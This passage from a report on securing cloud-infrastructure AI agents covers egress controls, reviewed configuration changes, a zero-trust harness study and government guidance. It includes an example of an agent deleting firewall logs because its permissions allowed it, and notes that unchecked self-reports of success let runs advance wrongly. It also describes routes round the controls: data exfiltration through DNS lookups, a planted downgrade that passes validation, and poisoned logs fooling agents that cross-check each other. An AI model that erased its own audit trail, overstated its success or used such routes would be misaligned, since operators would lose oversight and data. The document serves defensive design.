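An agent under this rule can't read a vendor's documentation or fetch an update by itself. If it needs the internet for a task, Podala Narasimha would send the traffic through an inspecting proxy and ask a person first. The rule can also be awkward to set up. Services such as the one running the model change IP addresses, so the filter has to use domain names. Google's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services can filter by domain name, though Microsoft charges extra for it. On Amazon's, the customer has to install other software.

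Data can still leave by some routes. Data in the agent's context has to go to the company that runs the model. The sample rules also allow lookups of any domain name, so an attacker could smuggle out small amounts of data in the names the agent looks up. Data can also leave through approved services, as Mandiant's GitHub test and Tenet's Cloudflare attack showed.

### Changes through reviewed configuration

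Many companies describe their servers and networks in files and use software to make the real systems match. An agent can propose an edit to a file, which a person reviews and merges before the software applies it. The company gets a record of every change and can usually undo one by restoring the previous file. Podala Narasimha proposes giving the agent this kind of alternative to every tool that changes a system directly.

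Operators can test an agent's proposed change before applying it. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers already have mature tools for checking whether a new configuration would cut off a service or break a policy. They also recommend applying a change to a small part of the system first and reversing it automatically if the results are bad. These checks work equally well for a person's edits and an agent's. But they detect changes that break things, so they may miss the planted downgrade if it breaks nothing.

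Review takes time, which matters most during an outage. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI driven infrastructure* argues that companies built their review process for people working at human speed, while an agent can submit a change, read the result and try again all night. HashiCorp has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that adds automatic checks to the process, but the problem is real. A reviewer with forty proposals waiting is in much the same position as an engineer with forty approval requests.

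Damage done while a change was in place can remain after the change is undone. Restoring the newer database removes the vulnerability, but an attacker who exploited it may already have copied the customer records or left another way in.

### A zero-trust harness for cloud work

Sakhinana and Runkana, at a Tata group research centre in India, combined most of these controls into what they call a zero-trust agent harness and tested it. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and assembles its input. Zero trust is the principle that a system should check the identity and permissions behind every request, even one from inside its own network. The design and figures below come from *Agentic Cloud Engineering* (2026), a blog post about their paper.

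The harness gives each agent its own identity and set of tools. A separate policy engine, which the model can't bypass, controls what the agent may do. Deployments run in a sandbox with restricted network access, and another program monitors for suspicious behaviour.

The workflow advances only when software can verify that each step succeeded. After writing a configuration, the agent must show that the files are valid, then that the deployment succeeded, and then that the application is running. If a check fails, the agent can diagnose the fault and try again, up to 20 times per task and for no more than two hours. It also has limits on tool calls and computation. Shah and Kathrotia, who cite the work, report that every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

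The tests covered 140 tasks in 14 areas of cloud work, with six kinds of deliberately introduced failure.

| Model | Tasks completed and verified | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Over 840 runs, the harness blocked every unauthorised use of a tool. It allowed 139 of 140 authorised requests and refused the other because of a misconfigured role. On these tasks, the ability to retry affected performance far more than the controls did. Without retries, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 12.9% of the tasks. When the researchers relied on the model's own reports of success instead of checking them, four runs wrongly moved forward.

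These results are good evidence that an agent can be capable under a strict harness, but weaker evidence about prompt injection, because *Agentic Cloud Engineering* reports no attack success rate. Blocking unauthorised requests would stop the planted role change. But the planted downgrade could pass all three checks, since the configuration would be valid, the deployment would succeed and the old database would run.

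### What customers have to do themselves

Cloud providers supply most of the tools for these defences, but customers have to set them up. AWS makes customers responsible for limiting the agent's permissions and vetting its data sources, and Microsoft leaves them to choose whether the agent needs approval.

How much work isolation takes also depends on the provider. In a comparison from late 2026, Podala Narasimha found that Google offers a fully managed sandbox for code that agents write, and Microsoft offers a managed way to isolate it. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

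### What governments advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance for operators of power stations, waterworks and other industrial systems. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises operators to write AI security duties into their cloud contracts and asks providers to document those duties in detail.

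The agencies also want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network. An AI system that only receives data can't change a valve setting, even if someone fools it. If an AI system fails, operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to do so.

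On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance specifically on AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, the fewest permissions that its tasks need, and human approval for high-stakes actions. It also advises against letting agents change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. In one of its examples, an employee without special rights asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice, which included live monitoring and ways to halt an agent.

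All of this fits David C's advice to restrict what the system can do with safeguards that aren't language models. The May document also recommends defences that depend on models, including prompt injection filters, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and agreement among several agents before a moderately risky action. David C is more sceptical and warns against filters that block known bad phrases and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Agreement among agents is a particularly doubtful safeguard because agents that read the same poisoned log, or another agent's summary of it, may all be fooled, as Seer and Cursor were.

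The documents also differ on which jobs are suitable for agents. David C leaves that to each system's owner, and the industrial guidance allows AI to control equipment under supervision. The May guidance is the strictest, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, it also advises them to plan for unexpected behaviour until standards mature, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Read literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks excludes much of what vendors sell infrastructure agents to do. Restarting a production application at night is not a low-risk task, and Microsoft's agent already resolves incidents inside the company without a human.
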